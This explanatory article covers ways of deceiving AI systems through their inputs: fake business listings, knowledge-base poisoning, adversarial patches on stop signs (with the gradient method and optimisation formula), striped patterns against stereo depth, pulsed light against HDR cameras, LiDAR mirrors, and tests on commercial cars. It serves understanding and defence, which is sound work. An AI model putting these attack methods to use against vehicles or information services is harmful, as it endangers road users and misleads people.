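# Deceiving AI systems through altered surroundings and false public listings

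## What does it mean to deceive an AI system through the world it observes?

Many AI systems act on information about places. A driver-assistance system reads lane lines and road signs through a camera, a navigation app estimates traffic from the phones of people on the road, and a chat assistant recommends a repair shop based on a map listing and its reviews. Deceiving such a system through its surroundings means leading it to a false conclusion by altering what it takes in, rather than by breaking into its computer and changing the data there. An attacker might hang a false sign by the road, register a shop that does not exist, or run software that imitates a hundred phones in a traffic jam.

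An AI system can be deceived through its surroundings in two ways. The model may read the scene correctly when the scene itself is false, as when a car follows lane lines that a prankster painted overnight. Or the model may misread a scene that would not mislead a person. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misread it, often in a way people overlook or find harmless, and an adversarial patch is a printed pattern that does this from one area of a scene. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge"), similarly distinguishes objects designed specifically to fool a perception system from ordinary objects that someone places or moves to mislead it. The difference matters because a better model may resist the patch, but even a very good model may be unable to tell from the image that neat, regular lane paint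 is in the wrong place.

### The path from a place to a decision

An AI system's information about a place starts as a scene, such as a stretch of road, or as a claim about one, such as "there is a pharmacy at number 12". A sensor captures the scene, or a person or program submits the claim. A model then interprets the input, and many systems save the result in a maintained record, which is a stored picture of places, roads and conditions that the system updates. Maps and databases of business listings are maintained records. Finally, the system acts on the information, for example by braking a car, changing a route or answering a question.

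*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides the middle of this path into more steps. Sensors produce images, laser point clouds and radar measurements. Software filters, synchronises and combines them, and models detect and classify the objects. The planning software then works from a list of those objects with their positions, speeds and labels. So the planner receives "speed limit 80" and perhaps a confidence score, but it may never receive the information that the sign has an odd glare or stands in a school street.

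The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described a fighter pilot's decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier apply this loop to AI agents, which are models that use tools repeatedly to pursue a goal. They argue that AI has to compress reality into forms a model can process. Attackers therefore "don't have to attack the territory; they can attack the map," meaning they can target the compressed version instead of the place itself.

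An error at one step does not always carry over to the next. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, describes how a patch on a road sign can lead to a missed detection, then a planning error, and then a broken traffic rule, assuming the vehicle has no map data. A car whose map already contains the stop sign may still stop, although someone could falsify the map too. Because errors do not always carry over, *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied systems, rejects classification accuracy as a sufficient measure and examines whether perception errors lead to unsafe plans or physical actions.

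### Evasion and poisoning

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens at deployment, when the attacker modifies an input to change the model's prediction. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, or tampers with the model's parameters, so that the finished model is faulty.

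Putting a sticker on a stop sign so that a car misreads it is evasion. Once a road crew removes the sticker, the next car reads the sign correctly. But if someone slips a thousand mislabelled images of stop signs into a training set, cleaning real signs won't correct a model that has already learned from those images.

The line between evasion and poisoning is less clear in practice, as several examples in the NIST document show. In 2016 Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours by talking to it, because the bot updated itself from its conversations. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter, which also kept learning from new mail. Both attacks look like evasion because the attackers fed inputs to a running system, but they are poisoning because they relied on the system learning from those inputs. The document also gives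 an industrial example, in which operators often retrain the software that watches a plant for attacks because the plant's normal signals drift over time. An attacker who supplies the right false sensor readings while the retraining data is being collected can make the detector miss a real attack later.

Maps blur the border further because they can spread an error without anyone retraining a model. Suppose a car misreads a speed sign altered with a sticker and uploads the reading to a shared map, and other cars then take the limit from the map. The error remains after the sticker is removed, though the model that misread the sign is unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar problem in text systems. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model searches a separate database before it answers, so changing the database changes the information available to the model without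 retraining it. They call the abuse of this "knowledge base poisoning" and cite work in which a single planted document served several hostile aims.

It therefore makes sense to use "poisoning" for putting false data into anything a system stores or learns from, so that the error persists after the encounter, and "evasion" for errors that end with the encounter. The same act by an attacker can be either one. A sticker on a road sign is evasion if a passing car misreads the sign and then discards the reading, but poisoning if the car sends that reading to a map. The person who places the sticker may not know which kind of car will drive by.

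### Two meanings of "world model"

Engineers use "world model" to mean two things. One is a record of where things are, such as roads, shops and obstacles, which an AI system builds or updates. The other, common in machine learning, is a learned simulator, a network trained on video or sensor logs to predict what happens next, such as what a car's camera will record if the car turns left.

Falsehoods are easier to remove from a record than from a learned simulator. An editor can find a non-existent shop in a record, check when it was added and delete it. Whatever a simulator learned from false recordings is spread across its numerical weights, so removing it may require retraining. The public deception discussed here mostly concerns records, but errors in a record can also affect a simulator when a developer trains it on driving logs labelled from a faulty map.

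### Three ways in

An attacker can change what an AI system's own sensors record. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, separates attacks that alter pixel values inside the computer from attacks that manipulate real-world signals such as road signs and flashlights. Only attacks on real-world signals work without access to the machine.

An attacker can also submit false entries to a public record, such as a fake business on a map or a review of a business the reviewer never visited. This doesn't require physically altering the place described.

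The remaining way is to falsify the signals of crowds or instruments. Many services infer conditions from devices they do not own. An attacker can mislead a traffic map that pools the speeds of thousands of phones by adding Sybil devices, which are simulated or duplicate devices that appear to be independent users. Similarly, a volunteer whose thermometer supplies data to a weather service can falsify the readings by warming it with a heat lamp.

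Gupta and Passerone rate what an attacker needs to target each kind of vehicle sensor. An attack on a camera, such as a printed patch, requires only a line of sight and low capability. Attacking LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, requires a calibrated laser and medium capability. Attacking radar requires radio equipment and medium to high capability. The cost entry in the first row of the table is based on those ratings. The other cost entries are a rough ordering by what each method requires, not measurements.

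| Way in | Cost | Reach | Duration | Physical presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing what a sensor records | Low for a printed pattern, higher for lasers or radio | Machines that pass the spot | Until someone removes it, or longer if a record stores the reading | At the site or within signal range |
| False entry in a public record | Low where checks are weak, rising with each check | Everyone who consults the record or a copy of it | Until someone corrects the record and its copies | Usually none |
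| False crowd or instrument signals | Depends on how many devices must agree | Everyone who relies on the estimate | While the signals last, or longer if a service archives them | None for simulated devices, some for tampering on site |

Presence is probably the column that matters most, since it limits scale. A person who wants to alter fifty road signs has to visit each one, in view of whoever is about, while someone in another country can submit fifty false listings without traveling. Raghavan and Schneier note that the instruments Boyd's pilots used were hard to tamper with from afar because "tampering meant physical access", whereas anyone can write a false claim in text. They also contend that physical observations were authenticated by their presence. If that means a physical signal can be trusted, it goes too far, since they themselves count stealth and jamming among the most successful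 attacks on radar. Still, the need to be there makes deception harder, and a false sign remains in place for someone to find.

### A shop that does not exist

Suppose a man hangs a professionally printed sign over the door of an empty unit. The sign reads "Orchard Street Cycle Repair" and gives a phone number, but no such shop exists. A mapping company's car photographs the street, and software reads the sign and creates a business listing at that address. A week later, a woman with a broken bicycle chain asks an AI assistant for a repair shop near the station, and the assistant gives her the name and number from the listing. When she calls, the man asks her for a deposit.

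Nothing on the company's side malfunctioned. The photograph was sharp, the software read every letter correctly, the database stored what it received, and the assistant repeated the listing accurately. But the company could have checked something at each step.

At the scene, a person at the door would have noticed dark windows and no bicycles. The camera car only needed the sign.

When the photograph came in, the company could have confirmed when and where it was taken and compared it with pictures from an earlier drive, which showed the unit empty. The difference would have been a reason to investigate further before publishing, though not proof of fraud, because new shops often open in empty units.

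The record would have been the easiest place to check. Staff could have looked for the firm in a business register, or asked the man to prove he had the use of the premises. Calling the number would have been a weaker test, since the man would have answered. The company could also have stored the basis of the listing ("one photograph of a sign") next to the name. Without that note, a shop known from a single sign looks the same in the database as one that has traded there for twenty years.

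Finally, the assistant could have searched for a second source that didn't rely on the sign. If three online directories copied the listing from the map, they add no new evidence, because all four listings are based on the sign. If the assistant found no independent confirmation, it could have told the woman so.

All of this has drawbacks. For example, a company that requires documents for every listing will delay honest new shops, some of which can show little more than a sign and a phone in their first month.

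### Authentic data and true data

Encryption, access controls and digital signatures protect data once it has been captured. They keep intruders out of the database and reveal whether someone altered a file in transit, but they don't guard against what the man in Orchard Street did.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2025), an industry group, maintains Content Credentials, the most developed scheme for vouching for photographs. A credential is a signed record that accompanies a file. It contains assertions, such as that a device created the image or that an editor changed it, and a cryptographic binding to the file, so that any later change to the image invalidates the record. Software that verifies a credential checks that it is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signer is on a known trust list. As C2PA explains, the check does not establish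 whether the provenance information is "true".

Suppose the mapping car photographs a shopfront sign for a shop that does not exist. Its camera signs the picture, a trusted time-stamping service confirms that the picture existed by a certain date, and every check passes. The photograph is authentic, meaning that it comes from where it claims to come from and nobody has altered it, but the sign it shows is false. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of such tools, explains that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. Trust in the signer is weak protection here, because the company may trust its own camera completely and the camera will still have recorded a false sign.

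Signing photographs still makes deception harder. If a map accepts only signed photographs from secure cameras, the man can no longer fake his shopfront on a laptop. He has to hang a physical sign, which costs money and exposes him. This protection depends on the cameras being secure. Young and colleagues found that a conventional offline camera cannot establish a photograph's provenance with high confidence, and that manufacturers would need to build protected hardware into the device.

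The same gap exists in self-driving vehicles. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) drove small research vehicles along a track using a neural network that chose a steering target from camera images. Five seconds into each 13-second run, a projector cast false lane lines onto the floor, where they stayed until the run ended. The vehicles' steering deviated strongly, but processing time and frame rate stayed close to normal because the camera was recording real light and the network was processing images as usual. By contrast, an attack that repeatedly recalculated changes to the images on board was detectable because it slowed the computer down.

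These vehicles moved at only one or two metres per second and had a single camera and no defences, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about cars on the road. The results are more useful for showing how hard an attack can be to diagnose. Nguyen and colleagues also altered the network's steering output in software, as an intruder might, and found the same broad pattern of large steering errors with little extra computing load. An engineer with only those measurements would struggle to tell whether the cause was an intruder in the vehicle's software or a projector beside the track.

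## How can a sticker, a patch or a light make a camera misread a scene?

An adversarial patch on a stop sign can make a model misread the sign even when a person can still read it. The patch's pattern exploits the arithmetic the model uses to turn pixels into a label, and attackers usually find the pattern by calculation.

### The loss and its gradient

An image classifier is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in the brightness of each pixel and returns a probability for each possible label, such as "stop" or "speed limit". During training, a program scores each answer with a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. For a real stop sign, the loss is 0.11 if the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. The program then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss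 changes with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

An attacker can do the same calculation but keep the weights fixed and change the pixels. The gradient then shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make a wrong label more likely.

A toy model classifies a sign from four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies them by the weights +2, −3, +1 and −2, adds the results and subtracts 1. A positive score means "speed limit" and a negative score means "stop". If all four pixels are at 0.5, the score is −2, which the logistic function converts to a 12% probability of "speed limit". An attacker then brightens the pixels with positive weights by 0.3 and darkens the others by 0.3. Each change raises the score, and together they add 0.3 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 2.4. The new score is 0.4, which gives a 60% probability of "speed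 limit".

A change of 0.3 would be easy to see, but a real image has many more pixels, and small changes to each one add up in the score. With 10,000 pixels and weights of about 0.04 each, changing every pixel by only 0.01 would move the score by 4, which is why an adversarial image can look untouched.

A patch changes a few pixels as much as possible and leaves the rest of the image alone. In the toy model, turning the first pixel white and the second black raises the score by 2.5, enough to change the answer without altering the other two pixels. The patch is plainly visible, but the attacker can print it and stick it on an object.

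### Computing a pattern that survives distance and printing

A pattern computed for one photograph tends to fail when the camera moves, because every pixel then lands somewhere else. The remedy is to compute it over many views at once. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the pattern that gives the smallest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(A(p,x,t)),\,y^{*}\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{NPS}(p)$$

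Here $p$ is the pattern, $x$ is a photograph of a scene and $t$ is a set of viewing conditions (distance, angle, lighting and the pattern's position). $A(p,x,t)$ is the scene with the pattern pasted in under those conditions. $f_\theta$ is the model with fixed weights $\theta$, $y^{*}$ is the label the attacker wants, and $J$ is the loss, which is small when the model gives $y^{*}$ a high probability. $\mathbb{E}_{x,t}$ is the average over randomly drawn scenes and conditions. $\mathrm{NPS}(p)$, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts.

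*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the averaging and named it expectation over transformation. The colour penalty comes from earlier work on fooling face recognition, and *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) applied it to road signs. For each colour in the pattern, the penalty multiplies the distances between that colour and all the printable colours. If the printer can produce the colour exactly, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero too.

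In this invented example, an attacker compares three patterns at three distances. The middle columns show the probability that the model gives to the attacker's label.

| Pattern | Close | Middle | Far | Average loss | Colour penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.31 | 0.00 | 2.31 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.86 |

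Pattern A works best for a single close photograph but worst for an approaching car. Pattern C does best on screen, but the printer would change its colours. Pattern B comes out best in the calculation. It works at all three distances, though never spectacularly. In a real attack, the program builds a pattern gradually rather than choosing one from a list. It draws a batch of scenes and conditions, averages the gradients, adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats.

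Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern that has to work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. Physical attacks therefore tend to be visible, and attackers disguise them as graffiti or art instead of hiding them.

### The dispute over moving cameras

Early researchers altered only digital images, and it wasn't obvious that such small changes would still fool a model after the images were printed and photographed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio computed adversarial images for Inception, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They printed the images and showed them to the model through a phone camera. A large fraction still fooled it, although the researchers hadn't adjusted the images for the camera.

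However, the camera faced the page roughly straight on, and the result may depend on the equipment. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) used the same design with six images and 113 photographs, and limited the changes to between 2 and 16 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. This time the standard attacks failed after printing. Attacks worked, often completely, only when the calculation accounted for the effects of printing and photography.

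Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, raised a different objection, that a car's camera captures a sign from many distances as the car approaches. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO, a widely used object detector, detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. Because the attack lost its effect at the longer distance, Lu and colleagues expected a car's system to detect the sign correctly in most frames.

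The experiment provides weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres, the detector missed most of the unaltered signs too, so an attack could do little to reduce detection further. None of the attack methods had been designed to work at more than one distance. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this when they asked whether anyone could build an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions.

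Athalye and colleagues tested whether an altered object could fool a classifier from many viewpoints. They computed a colour pattern over many simulated viewpoints, 3D-printed a turtle with that pattern, and photographed it 100 times from various positions. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of the photographs, something else wrong in 16% and a turtle in 2%. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso received that label in 59% of its photographs. In simulation, the classifier gave the intended label an average of 83.4% of the time across 200 combinations of object and target label. The experiment showed that the method can work across viewpoints, but it provided little evidence about traffic because it used small objects and a classifier that assigns one label to a whole picture.

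Eykholt and colleagues attacked road signs with a method they called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It uses real photographs of a sign from different positions and simulated changes, and a mask confines the pattern to parts of the sign's surface. When they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, a classifier of US signs labelled it "speed limit 45" in all 15 combinations of angle and distance (5 to 40 feet). Stickers shaped like graffiti succeeded in two-thirds of them. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour while recording with a phone, and the black and white stickers succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

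Those percentages depend on the researchers having cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it before the classifier saw it, a step that no car has. When they cropped less exactly, the same classifier labeled the sign "speed limit" 70% of the time on average, although 90% of its labels were still wrong. Confidence was often low. In one close view, the model gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

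The same critics next objected to how the RP2 researchers had cropped their images. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. A detector has to find the sign in a full scene before naming it, and the box it draws is never quite centred, so the pattern ends up shifted and rescaled. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings. Lu and colleagues argued that by cropping tightly, the RP2 researchers had removed most of the effects of distance and angle that they meant to test.

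This was a fair criticism of the claim about cars, but only weak evidence that detectors are safe, because neither group had yet computed a pattern against a detector over many views. Eykholt and colleagues had computed their stickers against two small classifiers. Lu and colleagues had aimed their earlier patterns at YOLO, but had computed each one from a single image. They soon used many views in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), computing a stop-sign pattern from videos of a camera approaching real signs. All three of their patterns worked when they inserted them digitally into video. As printed signs, two of them fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, which altered the sign far more, went undetected in a drive-by video, though the researchers suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind it had helped.

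The other group replied with a version of RP2 for detectors, first in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) and then in full in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). Their early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture, so they added random positions and rotations to the calculation. They also made the patterns smoother, since fine speckle blurs away with distance. YOLO v2 then missed a stop sign covered by an altered poster in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. With two stickers instead of a poster, it missed the sign in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. The group also made stickers that caused YOLO to detect stop signs on a bare wall or cupboard in 25% to 79% of frames.

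By 2018, both groups had built signs that a detector missed. The test was still very different from real driving. Recording began 30 feet from the sign, a distance that a car at 30 miles per hour covers in about 0.7 seconds. A car that had recognised the sign from farther away would already be braking. Eykholt and colleagues also tested the detector alone, without the software that combines frames and decides what the car should do.

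### Attacking a model without access to it

Most of these are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights but may be able to submit images and learn from the model's outputs. Otherwise, they compute the pattern on their own model and rely on transfer, the tendency of a pattern that fools one model to fool another.

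In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues built a patch meant to work in any scene. They optimized its average effect across many unrelated background images, sizes, rotations and positions, so an attacker needs to know nothing about the place. In one demonstration, a classifier labelled a picture as a banana with 97% confidence, then as a toaster with 99% confidence once the printed patch lay on the table. A picture of a real toaster had much less effect. They argue that the patch works because a classifier must choose one label for a picture with several objects in it, and the patch stands out to the model more than any real object does.

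To test whether a patch could fool a classifier it wasn't designed for, researchers computed one using four classifiers and tried it on a fifth. It worked, but the patch had to be considerably larger than the changes that fool a single known model on a single image. A printed patch fooled a commercial recognition app only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The researchers hadn't corrected for printable colours, which may partly explain why the printed patch was less effective.

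Altered stop signs can lose much of their effect outdoors. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues tested the same kinds of sign on Faster R-CNN, a detector they had not used to calculate the alterations. It missed the poster in 85.9% of frames indoors but 40.2% outdoors. For the sign with stickers, the figures were 58.9% and 18.9%. These figures may overstate the effect. Their copy of Faster R-CNN counted a detection only at 80% confidence, against 25% for YOLO, so a smaller fall in confidence was enough to make it miss the sign.

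A pattern computed to fool one model can also fool another, probably because models trained on similar pictures come to depend on similar features. It may fail, though, because it also exploits peculiarities of the first model. The second model may resize the image differently, divide it into different regions or have been trained on images of different roads, and the camera introduces further differences. An attacker who can't test the target in advance doesn't know which of these differences will matter.

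Researchers have tried to make patches transfer more reliably between models. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success rates for patches designed to work across detectors, both as photographed prints and in real scenes. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes an attack that searches among general kinds of pattern instead of tuning each pixel, so that the result depends less on one model's details. In its test, a ground robot with cameras at SUV height drove towards the patches and stopped two metres away. Both results suggest that higher success rates than the low figures of 2018 are possible. They don't show how likely a patch is to fool a particular commercial system, and tests on vehicles on sale are separate evidence.

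### Natural-looking patches on a small car

A patch that looks like coloured noise looks suspicious. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested patches that look more like pictures of a peacock, a dog or a bear in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*. An image generator makes each patch from a list of numbers. The attacker's program adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, so the patch still looks somewhat like a natural picture. The researchers stuck the printed patches on a stop sign and placed it in front of a QCar, a small research vehicle with a camera and an onboard detector.

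At 0.30 metres, average confidence was 0.78 for unaltered signs, and the largest natural-looking patches lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36. At 0.90 metres, the same patches lowered it by about 0.01 or less. A large plain white square lowered confidence by 0.27 at the closest distance, and at 0.60 metres a large plain black square lowered it more than any of the computed patches did. Much of the effect may therefore have come from covering part of the sign.

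The lowest average confidence for any combination of patch size and distance was about 40%. That would still count as a stop sign under the 25% threshold that Eykholt and colleagues used for YOLO v2, although individual frames may have fallen lower. The result is modest for a test that favoured the attacker. Both the car and the sign stood still, and the attacker had the unusual advantage of computing the patches on a larger model from the same family as the car's, trained on the same images.

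Because success depends on distance, any single success rate can mislead. *AdvScene* (2026) instead reconstructs real scenes from photographs and tests under which viewing conditions one fixed patch keeps working. This is closer to an attacker's real situation, because an attacker can't change a printed patch as the car approaches.

Showing the patch on a screen removes part of this limit, because the patch can then change during the encounter. *Beyond Crash* (2026) used a phone to show patches to a model that turns camera images into steering commands, running on a physical test platform. Without a patch, the model steered almost straight. In one of the two test environments, a patch meant to cause a left turn produced an average steering angle of 20.5 degrees to the left, and one meant to cause a right turn produced 13.1 degrees to the right. The error matters more than a drop in confidence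 because it reached the steering command, though a road vehicle may have other sensors and checks that a test platform lacks.

### Stripes and the distance to an obstacle

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with stereo cameras, which are two cameras mounted side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. Distance then follows from

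$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

where $Z$ is the distance to the point, $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the gap between the cameras and $d$ is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means that the point is 10 metres away.

Repeated patterns make the matching ambiguous. On a striped surface, each stripe looks like its neighbour, so the software may pair a stripe in the left picture with the wrong one in the right picture, even though both cameras recorded the stripes correctly. An error that changes the shift from 30 pixels to 40 makes the surface appear 7.5 metres away, and one that changes it to 20 makes the surface appear 15 metres away.

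The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a team led by the computer scientist Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of the patterned vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers used simulations and a real vehicle at a closed test facility. These conditions are much closer to real driving than a bench test with a toy car, but the university's announcement gives no success rates, speeds or distances, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

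Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error with no attacker present. This makes stripes different from a computed patch, and hard for a manufacturer to dismiss as an exotic threat. The team proposes changing how the software handles repeated patterns instead of training it on more examples.

*DepthVanish* (2025) found that simply repeating a computed texture, which had worked in digital images, performed poorly on a printed patch. When the researchers optimised the arrangement of the stripes together with the texture, the patch misled commercial Intel RealSense depth cameras under real conditions. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered an entire vehicle with a computed texture so that it blended into the background of the depth map, and tested the effect on Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving platform. Missing a real vehicle is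 a more serious error than detecting a phantom one, because the car will probably fail to brake instead of braking unnecessarily.

Light can confuse stereo matching as well. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes shining a separate beam at each of the two cameras. The software pairs the two bright spots as though they were one object and reports a nearby obstacle that isn't there.

### Pulsed light and cameras that combine exposures

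A camera facing both deep shade and bright sky cannot capture detail in both with one exposure. Many cameras therefore use high dynamic range (HDR) processing, which merges several exposures taken in quick succession, short ones for the bright areas and long ones for the dark areas. This works if the light stays the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsing lamp to change the light between exposures. Its flashes fall more heavily on some exposures than on others, so the camera merges pictures taken under different lighting.

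The attacker needs no gradients or other knowledge of the model, because the attack alters the image before any model receives it. Whether it works on a given camera depends on how that camera merges its exposures. Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors, in low light with the lamp two metres away, and the results varied widely. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% of those from a Wyze security camera lost at least 80% of their brightness compared with frames under a steady lamp of the same measured strength. Two other cameras mainly produced brighter images.

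The comparison with a steady lamp matters because any bright light can spoil a picture. Domeke and colleagues also tested a lamp that flashed at random. Measured against that lamp, the iPhone's rate fell to 24.9%, while the Wyze camera's stayed at 33.5%, so the evidence that timing causes the damage is stronger for the Wyze. A camera that used no HDR was also affected: 27.0% of its frames lost at least half their brightness, but only 1.0% went almost dark.

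The vehicle test used a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot. The car was parked, and the lamp stood three metres directly in front of the camera. Normally the display showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object was in the way. Under the pulsing lamp it showed no path at all. The image of a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23.0% of frames, while a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them.

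Domeke and colleagues did not observe what openpilot's models had detected or planned, and they don't claim that the car would have failed to brake. The effect was also limited in their simulations. It stayed below about 8% in daylight, and at night it dropped sharply beyond roughly 10 metres, a distance that a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers in 0.7 seconds. A fixed security camera at night seems more vulnerable, because an intruder can approach it slowly.

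### Mirrors and LiDAR

Radar and LiDAR do not depend on visible light, so they may still register an obstacle when a lamp has ruined the camera's picture. But LiDAR measurements are based on the assumption that light travels in a straight line. The sensor sends out a laser pulse, times the echo and places a point in the direction the pulse was sent.

A mirror can cause errors because a lidar sensor calculates each point's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. Suppose a tilted mirror 10 metres ahead deflects the pulse to a wall 6 metres to the side. The echo returns by the same route, and the sensor records a point 16 metres straight ahead, where there may be nothing. The mirror itself may send back very little light, so it can be missing from the data.

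*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) analyses this kind of deception for autonomous vehicles. It changes the estimate of how hard it is to attack LiDAR, because Gupta and Passerone's rating assumed a calibrated laser, whereas a mirror needs no electronics, timing or access to the sensor. But the mirror has to be in the right place and at the right angle, and someone has to leave this conspicuous object by the road.

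*MirrorGuard* (2026) tests a filter that uses the range, direction and reflectivity of each echo to remove phantom points. The tests used simulations at various mirror angles and vehicle speeds, along with nine real-world recordings of an earlier mirror attack. The filter has to confirm a phantom over time before removing it, and waiting longer delays the data the vehicle needs to drive. Glass-fronted buildings and wet roads also produce mirror images in ordinary traffic. The filter removed nothing from the vehicle's path in public recordings of city driving, which included a row of shopfronts, but nobody has yet tested it specifically on glass facades and wet roads.

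## Do these attacks work on vehicles and drones on sale?

Printed patterns that hide a traffic sign from a research model usually fail on cars on sale, although two worked every time on one car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of commercial traffic sign recognition, the feature that reads signs through a windscreen camera and displays them to the driver. Consumer drones that follow a person have been easier to fool.

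### Four cars on a parking roof

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, they listed five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which one they hadn't tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

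The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they relied on transfer, where a pattern computed on one model also works on others. They chose the three published methods that had already hidden printed signs this way: the RP2 stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, and two later methods called SIB and FTE. They ran each method on two research detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions of each sign. They drove towards each version three times at 5 miles per hour, starting about 50 metres away, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

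The last column of the table comes from a separate test of whether each car remembers a sign that has disappeared.

| Car and sign | Altered versions that fooled the car | Remembers a vanished sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two, one RP2 pattern and one SIB pattern, hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. Car 2 also read every altered speed limit sign.

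These results don't match the original papers, which reported that the patterns transferred to other models 18.9% of the time for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE. FTE did worst on the cars, with no successes, although its original paper had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car. RP2, with the lowest reported rate, produced one of the two successes. Transfer rates between research models therefore seem to be a poor guide to which car an attack will fool.

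Wang and colleagues also compare their overall success rate of 6.67% with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Part of the gap arises because the earlier papers mostly counted frames or short stretches of video in which the model missed the sign, while the new test counted whole drives. A car that misses a sign in half its frames can still display it in time.

With only three runs, the zeros in the table are stronger evidence against a reliable attack than against an occasional one. An attack that worked half the time would still fail all three times in one case out of eight. The researchers answer that the car had many chances to read the sign on each approach and that the outcome never varied between runs. The low speed also helped the cars. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so an attack has to keep the sign hidden for that long, compared with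 about 3 seconds at 35 miles per hour.

Map data cannot explain the failures, because the signs stood on the roof only for the tests and no map could have included them.

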